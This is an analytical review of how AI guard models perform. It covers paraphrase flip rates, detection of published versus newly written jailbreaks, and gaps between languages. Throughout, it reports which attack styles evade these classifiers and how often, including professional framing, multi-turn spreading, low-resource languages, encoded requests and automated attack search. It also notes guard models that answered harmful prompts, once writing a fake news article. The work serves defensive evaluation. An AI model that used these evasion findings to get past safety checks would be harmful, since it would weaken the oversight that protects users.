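
flip rate = originals with at least one rewording that gets the opposite label / all originals

Suppose a classifier labels 20 responses correctly, and researchers reword each response five times. The classifier mislabels only one rewording of each of six responses. Its flip rate is 6/20, or 30%, even though it labelled 94 of the 100 rewordings correctly.

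The flip rate also rises with the number of rewordings. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of changing the label, the flip rate is 23% with five rewordings and 64% with twenty. So flip rates from studies that use different numbers of rewordings are not comparable.

A classifier can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. One that labels every response "safe" has a flip rate of zero and misses every harmful response. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) found a similar problem in medical models that answer questions about images. One model changed its answers for only 1.5% of items when the questions were reworded, but the paper classed 98.5% of its outputs as "dangerous" because they were consistent without depending on the image.

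### Flip rates in six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos tested a larger and a smaller version of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. They used a small LLM to reword responses based on ToxiGen, then grouped the originals by each guard model's safety score. Fewer than 1% of responses scoring at least 0.75 changed label when reworded. The rate was 36% to 75% for responses scoring 0.25 or less, which the models had confidently labelled unsafe, and 24% to 83% for those with scores in between.

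The average flip rate for the larger Llama Guard was 45%, but that average weights the three groups equally regardless of size. For the larger Granite Guardian, the 0.06% flip rate among confidently safe responses implies at least 1,500 responses in that group. The confidently unsafe groups may have been much smaller. If so, the flip rate across all responses was far below the published average.

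Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning. The same LLM wrote them and checked whether they were equivalent to the originals. On a separate set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted at its normal setting were close in meaning. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected most of the genuine paraphrases.

Sentences written and checked by people provide firmer evidence. Pinneri and Louizos wrote refusals in different styles and paired them with many prompts. The larger Llama Guard gave every refusal an average safety score above 0.95. But "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" scored 0.99 lower than the standard refusal on at least one prompt. An operator who looked only at averages would miss these occasional false alarms.

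English rewording may matter less in other kinds of guard, such as those that check an AI agent's actions. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found that translation changed more of these guards' verdicts than English rewording did, after they subtracted the changes caused by a trivial spacing edit.

### Retraining on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to score rewordings more consistently. For each set of n rewordings, they calculated a target score p̂ from the model's own scores, p₁ to pₙ. They then trained the model to reduce the average distance from that target:

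(1/n) × Σ|pᵢ − p̂|

This method needs no new human labels, but its results depend on the target score. Using the mean score often produced the fewest flips, but it pushed the models towards labelling everything safe. Accuracy on BeaverTails fell by 0.7 points on average for the larger models and 1.3 for the smaller ones. The researchers therefore adjusted the target when a set of scores was lopsided. If a few rewordings scored much safer than the rest, they set it closer to the less safe majority.

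With this adjustment, the published average flip rate fell by about 58% across the six models. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three points for five of them and barely changed for the sixth. The smaller ShieldGemma's flip rate fell the most, from 35% to 7%, but even after retraining it was not a useful classifier on BeaverTails, where it classified only 49% of responses correctly.

In one example from Llama Guard, "Don't let anyone in" had a safety score of 0.21 before retraining, and "Prevent any unauthorized access" had 0.90. After retraining, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44. The model now labeled both sentences "unsafe", although the second is ordinary security advice. The sentences also differ slightly in meaning, since preventing unauthorized access doesn't mean keeping everyone out.

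Retraining had mixed results on styles absent from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. All six models flipped less often on responses they had confidently labelled unsafe, but three flipped more often on responses they had confidently labelled safe. For the larger Granite Guardian, that second rate rose from 19% to 27%. Retraining it this way could therefore cause more false alarms when users or LLMs adopt an unfamiliar style.

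Neither Eiras and colleagues nor Pinneri and Louizos tested a commercial moderation service. The closest evidence is from a GovTech test in which random typing errors lowered the F1 of OpenAI's current model on Singlish text. Customers can measure a service's flip rate themselves using only its verdicts and a set of carefully checked paraphrases. They would also need labelled examples to find out whether its consistent verdicts were correct.

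## Guard models on published and on unseen attacks

A guard model can score well on published test sets because it has learned what published attacks look like. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on published and newly written prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. The published set contains far more harmless prompts than the new set, which distorts the comparison. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard still does much worse on the new set, but two other models do about equally well on both.

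### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

The test had 1,445 English prompts, of which 1,300 came from published sources: plain harmful and harmless requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreak prompts, and ordinary messages to the open chatbot project OpenAssistant. The other 145 were new, and ten of those were harmless. The largest groups of new prompts presented a request as research (47) or as company business (28). The rest included social engineering, attempts to override instructions, borderline questions and openly dangerous requests.

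Young gave each prompt once to each model. A program parsed the reply and counted it as correct if the model flagged a harmful prompt or passed a harmless one. It counted replies it couldn't parse as errors. Young left out commercial moderation services because their terms restrict adversarial testing.

The rows of the study's dataset table sum to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total of 1,445, and the extra 100 are all harmless. The calculations below use the study's totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, because these add up to 1,445 and fit its published accuracy figures.

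### The gap on harmful prompts alone

With those totals, 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that never flagged anything would be right on 38% of the published prompts and 7% of the new ones. Its accuracy would drop by 32 points, even though it caught no harmful prompts in either set. The reported drop for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was 26 points.

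Qwen3Guard caught 90–91% of the harmful published prompts but 29–36% of the harmful new ones, as calculated from its reported accuracy and recall. It classified 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, or 49 of 145. Only ten of the 145 were harmless, so it caught 39 to 49 of the 135 harmful ones. Across both sets, it caught 82.0% of the 935 harmful prompts, or about 767, which leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 published ones.

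The table applies the same arithmetic to the nine models for which Young gives separate results on new prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model | Reported accuracy, published → new | Harmful published prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 → 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 → 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 → 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
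| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 → 27.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 → 24.1 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.9 → 51.0 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 → 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 → 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1 → 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

The three most accurate models did catch far fewer of the new harmful prompts than of the published ones. For Qwen3Guard, the drop is between 53 and 62 points, so the reported 57 was about right. The larger Llama Guard already missed nearly four in five of the published harmful prompts, so it did not get noticeably worse on the new ones. ShieldGemma-9B's drop is less than half the reported 28 points.

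Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and ranks Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points on unseen prompts. But Granite flagged 26% of harmless prompts, while Qwen3Guard flagged at most 9%. Subtracting those rates from each model's recall on the new harmful prompts leaves about 20 to 28 points for both. Granite therefore caught more of the new attacks mainly because it flagged more prompts overall, including harmless ones.

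Young also found that the smaller versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were more accurate than the larger ones, and suggested that larger models may memorise benchmark patterns. But the smaller Llama Guard misclassified 36% of harmless prompts, so its higher recall is weak evidence that it is the better classifier. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models and found that the larger versions of both did better. The larger Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 73 and the smaller one 48, while the larger ShieldGemma had 60 and the smaller one 49.

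The new set is small, and Young gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Young also acknowledges that the prompts may favour attack styles that were expected to succeed. Neither problem could plausibly explain a drop of more than 50 points, but they make small differences between models on the new prompts unreliable.

### Requests framed as business

Professional framing presents a request as part of somebody's job or studies. On the 28 business-framed prompts, the models were wrong 96.8% of the time. They passed 87.3% as safe, and most of the other errors were replies without a readable verdict. The smaller Llama Guard did best, catching 7 of the 28 (25%).

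The percentages fit nine models, not ten. Nine models would have given 252 verdicts on these prompts, 8 of them correct. If 7 of those came from the smaller Llama Guard, the other eight models together caught one business-framed prompt in 224 attempts. The smaller Llama Guard may not have been detecting the attacks either, since it flagged 25% of these prompts but a larger share of harmless ones.

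Research framing worked less often, with an error rate of 76.6%. The rate was between 84% and 89% for borderline questions, social engineering and multi-step requests.

Some of these errors depend on debatable labels. Young's examples of harmful prompts include a bereaved customer asking for a late refund, a question about how a company detects tampering with its machinery, and a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. Asking for a late refund breaks no ordinary content policy, even if the refund might break a shop's rules. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels for the new prompts (Cohen's kappa of 0.89), so they evidently applied the same standard, but the guard models may have been built for a different one.

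The study has no matching set of harmless business requests. Security testers and fraud investigators ask questions similar to Young's 28 prompts for work, and a guard model that blocked all such questions, harmless or not, would score perfectly on those prompts.

### Guard models that answered the prompt

Two models sometimes replied to a prompt instead of classifying it, which Young calls "helpful mode". NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one case, Granite-Guardian wrote a fake news article. Young suggests that both models had reverted to the behaviour of the general-purpose chat models they are based on.

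Young warns that this turns a defence into a source of harmful content. That would require an application to show users the guard model's output, but normally only software reads it. The more common risk is that the software finds no verdict in the output and has to either block the prompt or let it through.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's results depend heavily on how an operator treats unreadable verdicts. The model flagged 50% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, and gave no readable verdict on about 38%. It flagged 26% of harmless prompts and passed 66%, and gave no readable verdict on 9%. An operator who blocked every prompt without a "safe" verdict would stop 87.5% of harmful prompts and 34% of harmless ones. An operator who blocked only flagged prompts would stop 50% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones.

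The test set-up may have contributed to the problem. When Young tried seven prompt templates, between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs were unreadable. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested 35 guard models, each with its developer's own prompt format. In that test, Nemotron caught 67% of plain harmful requests and 60% of attacks from S-Eval, a public benchmark, compared with 45% of harmful prompts in Young's test. The two tests also used different prompts, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

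In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested other language-model guards on 203 prompt injections, which are inputs meant to replace a model's instructions. The guards failed to flag many of the injections but kept working as classifiers, so "helpful mode" may be limited to particular models or set-ups.

Accuracy also varied with the template, from 48.6% to 69.3% for ShieldGemma-2B but only from 85.8% to 86.8% for Qwen3Guard. Young suggests that such stability may indicate how well a model generalises to new attacks. But Qwen3Guard, the most stable of the five models in this experiment, also had the largest drop on new prompts.

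### Contamination, overfitting or policy

A guard model could perform differently on published and new prompts for three reasons. Its training data may contain the test items (contamination). It may have learned features that published attacks share, without having seen the test items themselves (overfitting to published styles). Or its policy may never have covered the new requests. More varied training examples could reduce overfitting, but they would not settle whether a guard model should block a dubious refund request.

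Young says contamination may explain the results but concedes that the study does not prove it. The results on the published prompts give some reason to doubt this explanation. The models were wrong on 57% of one collection of jailbreak prompts, which people had posted online in 2022 and 2023, and on 55% of the other. On JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests, they were wrong only 9% to 28% of the time, depending on the category. Seven or more of the ten models failed on each of 291 prompts, at least 146 of which were published. If developers did train on all these collections, many of the models learned little from them.

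Testing models on new requests with an openly harmful purpose would help separate the causes. If a model caught these as reliably as published requests, memorisation could not explain its high scores on the published ones. Young wrote some requests of this kind, but the reported results are hard to reconcile. The study's published totals imply that nine models were right about 92% of the time on the 40 new prompts outside the five worst categories, but its overview puts detection in the new categories at no more than 50%.

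*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides better evidence that overfitting to style can produce a large gap without contamination. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal representations of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The usual test trains a classifier on part of every dataset and scores it on the rest. Fomin's stricter test trains it on all but one dataset and scores it on the one left out. Neither test scores a classifier on its own training items.

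The classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had a ROC AUC (0.5 is random guessing) of 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across the four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

The classifiers could take a shortcut because the datasets were easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognising their source. But there was also a large drop of 12.5 points on a group of datasets that contained both kinds, so single-label datasets don't fully explain it. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap. Fomin built these classifiers for the experiment,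 and the drop may be larger or smaller in commercial guard models.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several forms of contamination, including exact copies of test items, paraphrases, and exposure to the templates behind the items. It notes that no single method detects every form, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that the training data was clean.

Oblakov and colleagues found that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English safety test, and 10.0% of the S-Eval attacks overlapped with the training data of their own model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. They also marked Nemotron's Aegis-2.0 score as unreliable because NVIDIA had derived some of Nemotron's training data from that set. Nemotron had the best F1 on the Aegis-2.0 prompts, 0.87, but four other models scored 0.86. Its known overlap gave it no obvious advantage, although the other models may have undetected overlaps too.

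A guard model can also appear to generalise poorly because the unseen prompts are outside its scope. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data but 0.000 on 200 unseen JailbreakBench prompts, and interprets this as evidence of memorisation. But ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injections, and the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful. In Fomin's test, what appears to be the same detector also flagged none of the plain harmful requests. The detector may have memorised its training data, but a score of zero on requests it was not designed to flag is poor evidence of that.

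Overfitting to published attack styles and a policy mismatch are both credible explanations for Qwen3Guard's results, and contamination is also possible. Young's test cannot separate these explanations because its new prompts differed from the published ones in source, style and sometimes the definition of harm.

### Detection by attack family

Wang and colleagues compared guards across several families of attack, including some that adapt to the system being tested. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each of four guards flagged when checking only the prompt. For families with two attacks, it gives the range. The versions of Llama Guard and Prompt Guard are older than the ones Young and Fomin tested. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

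| Attack family | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Prompt Guard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual jailbreaks collected online | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Optimised by automated search | 52–61 | 98 | 58–92 | 99–100 |
| Written by another LLM | 32–54 | 94–100 | 6–100 | 93–98 |
| Disguised intent | 16 | 50 | 6 | 64 |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 5 | 20 | 0 | 65 |
| Spread over several turns | 0–3 | 2–24 | 0–1 | 4–26 |

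WildGuard and GuardReasoner caught nearly all the attacks in the first three families, but far fewer of those that hid their intent or spread a request over a conversation. WildGuard's recall of 37–44% on Young's new prompts fits this pattern, since professional framing also hides intent.

High recall came with more false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested the guard models on harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, and WildGuard flagged more than 10% of them. The scaled scores in the paper's overall ranking imply false alarm rates of at least about 12% for WildGuard, 10% for GuardReasoner, 5% for Llama Guard and 2% for Prompt Guard.

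WildGuard passed 80% of the Bengali prompts, but the LLM behind it, Llama 3 8B, gave a seriously harmful answer to only about 4%. The most effective multi-turn attack, by contrast, succeeded in 91% of attempts without a guard and 96% with WildGuard checking prompts. Even with checks on the LLM's answers as well as the conversation, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

Guards also differ in which kinds of harmful prompt they catch best. In Fomin's test, Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks, and flagged 3% of harmless prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of the plain requests and 49% of the jailbreaks, and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard's poor detection of jailbreaks helps explain the larger Llama Guard's low recall in Young's test, where 700 of the 800 harmful published prompts were jailbreaks.

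The two largest comparisons from 2026 use mostly public attacks, so they provide little evidence about unseen ones. Wu and colleagues combined harmful prompts in ten attack styles from S-Eval with harmless prompts from real conversations. On this set, the larger PolyGuard caught 90% of harmful prompts and flagged 9% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 88. Encoded requests were the hardest style. When judging an LLM's answers to these requests, PolyGuard had an F1 of 30, compared with 84 over all answers.

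In Oblakov and colleagues' results, familiar attack wording sometimes made little difference to detection. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 72% of S-Eval's plain harmful requests and 68% of its attacks, and Llama Guard 3 caught 43% and 42%. YuFeng-XGuard-8B caught more of the attacks (95%) than of the plain requests (81%). But at least five of the researchers behind YuFeng-XGuard also worked on S-Eval, so the model may have had an advantage on that benchmark. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, so over-flagging may have raised some of these figures.

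Even a test with freshly generated attacks can give a misleading result if it uses only one method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter guard model against two automated attacks. An evolutionary search got past the guard in 3% of attempts, using a median of 720 candidate prompts per harmful request. An attack directed by an LLM got past it in 19% of attempts, using a median of 24.

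## Company-built guard models that claim broad language coverage

Newer guard models have closed much of the gap between English and other languages. Several score about as well in other languages as in English when they check an LLM's responses. On users' prompts, most still do worse outside English, by about 5 points of F1 in the best cases and more than 20 in the worst. Alibaba, NVIDIA and Meta (in its Llama Guard series) built models with fixed categories of harm, and Alibaba and NVIDIA trained theirs on translated examples. OpenAI and Mistral instead built classifiers that take the customer's own written policy as input each time they check a text.

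### Training on translated examples

Alibaba claims the widest coverage, 119 languages and dialects. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the training set. They used LLMs to write harmful prompts for each category in their policy, along with harmless prompts of similar structure, so that the classifier would not learn to react to structure alone. They also collected responses, including harmful ones from models without safety training. They then labeled the examples by a vote among several Qwen models and used Alibaba's translation model to translate them into 15 more languages.

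Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. To create the "controversial" label, its developers trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that some flagged content more readily than others, and applied the label to items on which the models disagreed. An operator can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The 1.19 million training examples cover far fewer than 119 languages. Nearly half are in Chinese or English, another 47% are in eleven other named languages, and under 6% are in any other language. For most of the 119, Alibaba relies on transfer through Qwen3, the underlying language model. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts in 40 languages and responses in 17, which leaves about two-thirds of the claimed languages without a published score.

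NVIDIA calls its Nemotron Safety Guard a "leading multilingual content safety model". *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained version 3 by converting an English dataset into eight more languages. One LLM separated examples tied to a particular culture from generic ones, and another rewrote the cultural examples for each target culture, still in English, changing details such as names, places and festivals. Four models relabelled the results, and the team kept only those whose majority label matched the original. The team then translated everything with Google Translate, partly because, unlike an LLM, it does not refuse to translate harmful text. Finally, they translated each example back into English and discarded it if its safety label had changed. This check guards against the softening of abuse that GovTech suspected in its own machine-translated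 training data.

Most of the improvement came from training on translated data. Across eight multilingual tests, NVIDIA's earlier English model had an average F1 of 64.2. Training on translations without cultural adaptation raised it to 81.7, and adaptation raised it to 82.8. With synthetic jailbreak prompts and stricter filtering, the final model reached 84.2. On RTP-LX, which Joshi and colleagues describe as a test of culturally specific toxic content, adaptation lowered the score slightly, from 90.4 to 89.9. The adaptation may have been too shallow to help. GPT-4o rated its quality at 3.74 out of 5, and the team found that the LLM adapting the texts sometimes returned them unchanged.

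The team also varied the number of training languages and tested each version on 17 languages. Average F1 on prompts was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve, so most of the gain came between two and four. This supports NVIDIA's claim that a model trained on nine languages can handle more than 20. But the additional test languages were Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew, Portuguese, Polish, Russian and Swedish, all of which have plenty of text available for training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about languages with less text, such as Khmer or Yoruba.

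The newer Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 in tests by both Alibaba and NVIDIA. On NVIDIA's eight tests, Llama Guard 4 averaged 57.8 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 63.9. Both companies are Meta's rivals, and Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 3 in GovTech's test in Singapore's languages, so the order may depend on the test set. Llama Guard 3 shows almost no language gap on RTP-LX, but only because it does poorly there in English too, with an F1 of 50.0. It scored 99.0 on the prompts in HarmBench, so Meta's policy probably doesn't cover much of what RTP-LX counts as toxic.

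### Reading a policy at run time

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The operator supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Because the policy is part of the input, the operator can change the rules without retraining the model. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for example, OpenAI published teen-safety policies written as prompts for the model.

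OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model to developers who lack enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk. Most people who moderate a low-resource language are in that position, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) contains no classification results by language. It does report scores on exam questions translated into 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller model answered 82% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 64% in Swahili and 53% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that these scores do not directly measure classification, but a model that does poorly on exam questions in Yoruba will probably also misread some harmful requests in Yoruba.

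The jailbreak tests in the same report measure whether the model itself gives harmful answers, not whether it flags attacks. In another test, which is more relevant to classification, a user's message tried to override the system's instructions. The larger model followed the system's instructions 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. A text under review can also contain instructions, so an attacker might be able to influence the verdict, but OpenAI did not test this.

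*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Mistral's much smaller alternative, a classifier with 3 billion parameters. It answers one yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence, without writing any reasoning. Like other guard models, it computes a score from its raw values for the two possible answers. It flags the item if the score exceeds 0.5.

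The question format let the team combine public datasets with incompatible categories, because any label can become the answer to a question. Most of the 54.1 million training examples came from such datasets. The team also paired harmful texts with questions about harms they did not contain, to teach Shieldstral to answer "no" in those cases. For another 4.4 million examples, an LLM rewrote harmless texts to include one kind of harm but not a closely related one.

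To test Shieldstral on unfamiliar rules, Calvi and colleagues wrote 52 narrow categories that differed from the training categories in name and scope. An LLM rewrote each harmless text twice, adding the target harm to one version and a similar harm to the other (for example, physical violence and kidnapping). Both versions were unsafe, so a classifier could succeed only by checking for the specific harm it was asked about. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, a newer guard model that also accepts written policies, scored 91.8, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

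This result depended on the generated examples. On a separate validation set, a version trained only on public data scored 61.1, while one trained on both public and generated data scored 84.4. Merging the weights of several versions raised the score to 88.7. Before this training, the base model answered "no" to every item and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer was "yes" for the other 62.2%. Answering "yes" to everything would therefore have scored about 77 on the same measure, so 88.7 is good but less impressive than it first appears.

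A single question is also much easier to apply than a full set of company rules. When OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was right 43.6% of the time. Small errors add up under this scoring. A model that was 86% accurate on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

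Calvi and colleagues do not say what language they used to test Shieldstral on unfamiliar rules, but every example they print is in English. They did not use the policy benchmark in African languages from *UbuntuGuard* (2026). The score of 91.3 is therefore no evidence that Shieldstral can apply a new policy written in Swahili, or apply a new policy to a Swahili text.

### What the developers tested

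The table summarises the developers' papers. The Llama Guard row uses Alibaba's and NVIDIA's tests, and its language count comes from Bansal and Mishra. "Pooled" languages are those that a paper combines into one score after listing up to ten separately.

| Guard model | Languages claimed | Languages tested | Source of test data | F1, English → pooled languages | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
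| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict mode) | 119 | 40 for prompts, 17 for responses | Public sets, translated by people (prompts) or an LLM (responses) | Prompts 92.1 → 83.9; responses 78.4 → 77.0 | No separate score reported |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | More than 20 | 20 | NVIDIA's machine translations and five public sets | 84.2 on average over nine languages, including English | F1 of 91.8 for prompts and 94.4 for responses |
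| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 8 for Llama Guard 3 | As for Qwen3Guard | As for Qwen3Guard | Prompts 50.0 → 46.0 and 37.6 → 42.7; responses 69.7 → 65.4 and 66.4 → 52.2 | F1 of 72.3 and 69.6 for prompts |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Not reported | Not reported for classification | Not reported for classification | Not reported | Not reported for classification |
| Shieldstral | Not reported | 28 in one public set, 17 in another | Public sets, translated by people or an LLM | Prompts 91.4 → 68.7; responses 88.4 → 88.5 | No separate score reported |

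Only NVIDIA reports a separate score for flagging attacks in several languages. Its test set has 8,883 items in nine languages, but they come from the same synthetic collection as the model's jailbreak training data. The version trained without that data still scored 88.5 on the prompts, so the attacks cannot have been very unusual. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing and obfuscation may get past Qwen3Guard. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard caught only about a third of the new harmful prompts.

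Calvi and colleagues also ran their rivals' models on the two multilingual sets, so the F1 scores in the table can be compared directly. WildGuard has no dedicated multilingual training, and its scores show how large the gap used to be.

| Guard model | Prompts: English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Pooled | Responses: English | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.4 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
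| Llama Guard 4 | 56.9 | 44.6 | 51.5 | 42.8 | 48.0 | 65.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.6 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 89.6 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 83.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.7 | 87.4 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Shieldstral | 91.4 | 83.5 | 77.9 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 88.4 | 88.5 |

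On prompts, WildGuard scores 49 points lower in the pooled languages than in English. The drop is about 5 points each for Nemotron 3.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard, and 23 for Shieldstral. These three newer models all accept written policies, but their drops differ, so that feature does not determine how well a classifier handles other languages. Qwen3Guard's drop looks larger here than in Alibaba's own test because Calvi and colleagues averaged its strict and loose modes.

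Shieldstral's multilingual performance is weaker than its average score suggests. Its average F1 on text was 84.9, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's and slightly above the 84.0 that The Decoder reports for Qwen3Guard. But eleven of the thirteen text benchmarks are English-only. On prompts in the pooled languages, Shieldstral trails gpt-oss-safeguard by almost 14 points. In Indonesian it trails by 23, and its score there corresponds to a recall of only about 38%, assuming every flag was correct. Calvi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in an appendix. They had an incentive to present Shieldstral favourably, which makes the low scores they report more credible than the high ones.

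The Indonesian results also suggest that something is odd about the test prompts or their labels. Qwen3Guard's training set contains more Indonesian than French, but in strict mode the model scored 75.3 on RTP-LX's Indonesian prompts and 90.8 on its French ones. Most of the other recent models also did unusually badly in Indonesian. Labels cannot explain why Shieldstral did so much worse than gpt-oss-safeguard on the same items.

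The better results on responses need a similar check, because Calvi and colleagues' table combines two test sets in different proportions for English and for the pooled languages. Alibaba's test on PolyGuard's responses avoids this problem because it uses translations of the same items in 17 languages. Qwen3Guard scored 78.4 in English and between 76.6 and 78.2 in each of the eight other languages listed separately. WildGuard's score fell from 74.5 in English to 58.8 in the pooled languages. Newer training has therefore nearly closed the gap on these responses. But an LLM translated them, and Qwen3Guard was also trained on machine translations, so responses that people wrote in each language might be harder to classify.

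### A policy in one language and a text in another

When a classifier reads a written policy, the policy and the text it checks may be in different languages, a problem that classifiers with fixed categories avoid. An aid organisation might write its rules in English and serve people who write in Farsi. If it keeps the English policy, the classifier has to apply English definitions to Farsi wording. If it translates the policy, the classifier may understand the Farsi rules less well, and a translated term may cover slightly different behaviour. Shieldstral's synthetic training examples used English questions even when the text was in another language, so a question in Farsi would be less familiar to it.

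Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested how much the language of a policy affects a guard's judgments. The team wrote 30 scenarios involving asylum seekers' questions or interviews by asylum officers, and translated them into Farsi. Three LLMs answered all 60 prompts, giving 180 answers. Three guards then judged every answer under an English policy and a Farsi version with the same meaning. The guards were FlowJudge and Glider, which rate answers against custom criteria, and GPT-5-nano, a small general-purpose LLM that gave a pass-or-fail verdict. The team tested neither gpt-oss-safeguard nor Shieldstral.

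The policy covered risks that a general safety classifier would miss. Advising a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy, for example, sounds harmless but could expose them to arrest. Other rules required accurate legal information, a respectful tone and realistic advice.

Changing the policy's language shifted Glider's score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of the 180 answers, or 43%. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict on 15% of answers, averaged over three runs, and FlowJudge's score changed by two points or more on 1.7%. But FlowJudge gave nearly every group of answers a higher average than the human rater did, so its consistency may come partly from approving almost everything.

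Glider's scores were closer to the human ones under the English policy in five of six comparisons. GPT-5-nano, however, failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and only 3 under the Farsi one, while the human rater failed none. The problem with Farsi was clearer in the written explanations. Glider sometimes criticised an answer for names and terms that did not appear in it, and in one case it assumed the user was Syrian. Mozilla.ai reports that such made-up details were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi.

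The test is too small to estimate how often this happens in general. It covered one pair of languages, and one of the researchers supplied all the human ratings. Mozilla.ai ran FlowJudge and Glider only once, so some of Glider's changes may be random and would also appear if it scored the same answer twice under the same policy. The team recommends adding examples in each language to the policy and telling the guard that the policy's language should not affect the score, but it has not yet tested either.

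### False alarms, delay and size

Qwen3Guard catches more toxic prompts in strict mode, which counts those it labels "controversial" as unsafe, than in loose mode, which counts them as safe. On Arabic prompts in RTP-LX, its F1 was 88.4 in strict mode and 43.5 in loose mode. Assuming every flag was correct, recall fell from about 79% to 28%. In English, F1 fell much less, from 92.1 to 74.8. Qwen3Guard evidently labels many toxic Arabic prompts "controversial" when it would label similar English prompts "unsafe".

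An operator could use strict mode everywhere, but on ToxicChat's real English conversations, F1 was 82.8 in loose mode and only 68.9 in strict mode. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags and more, so its recall cannot be lower, and the drop must come from additional false alarms. Using strict mode only for Arabic would limit false alarms in English, but it might block more harmless messages from Arabic speakers. Zhao and colleagues report only F1 for each language, so an operator can't tell how many more.

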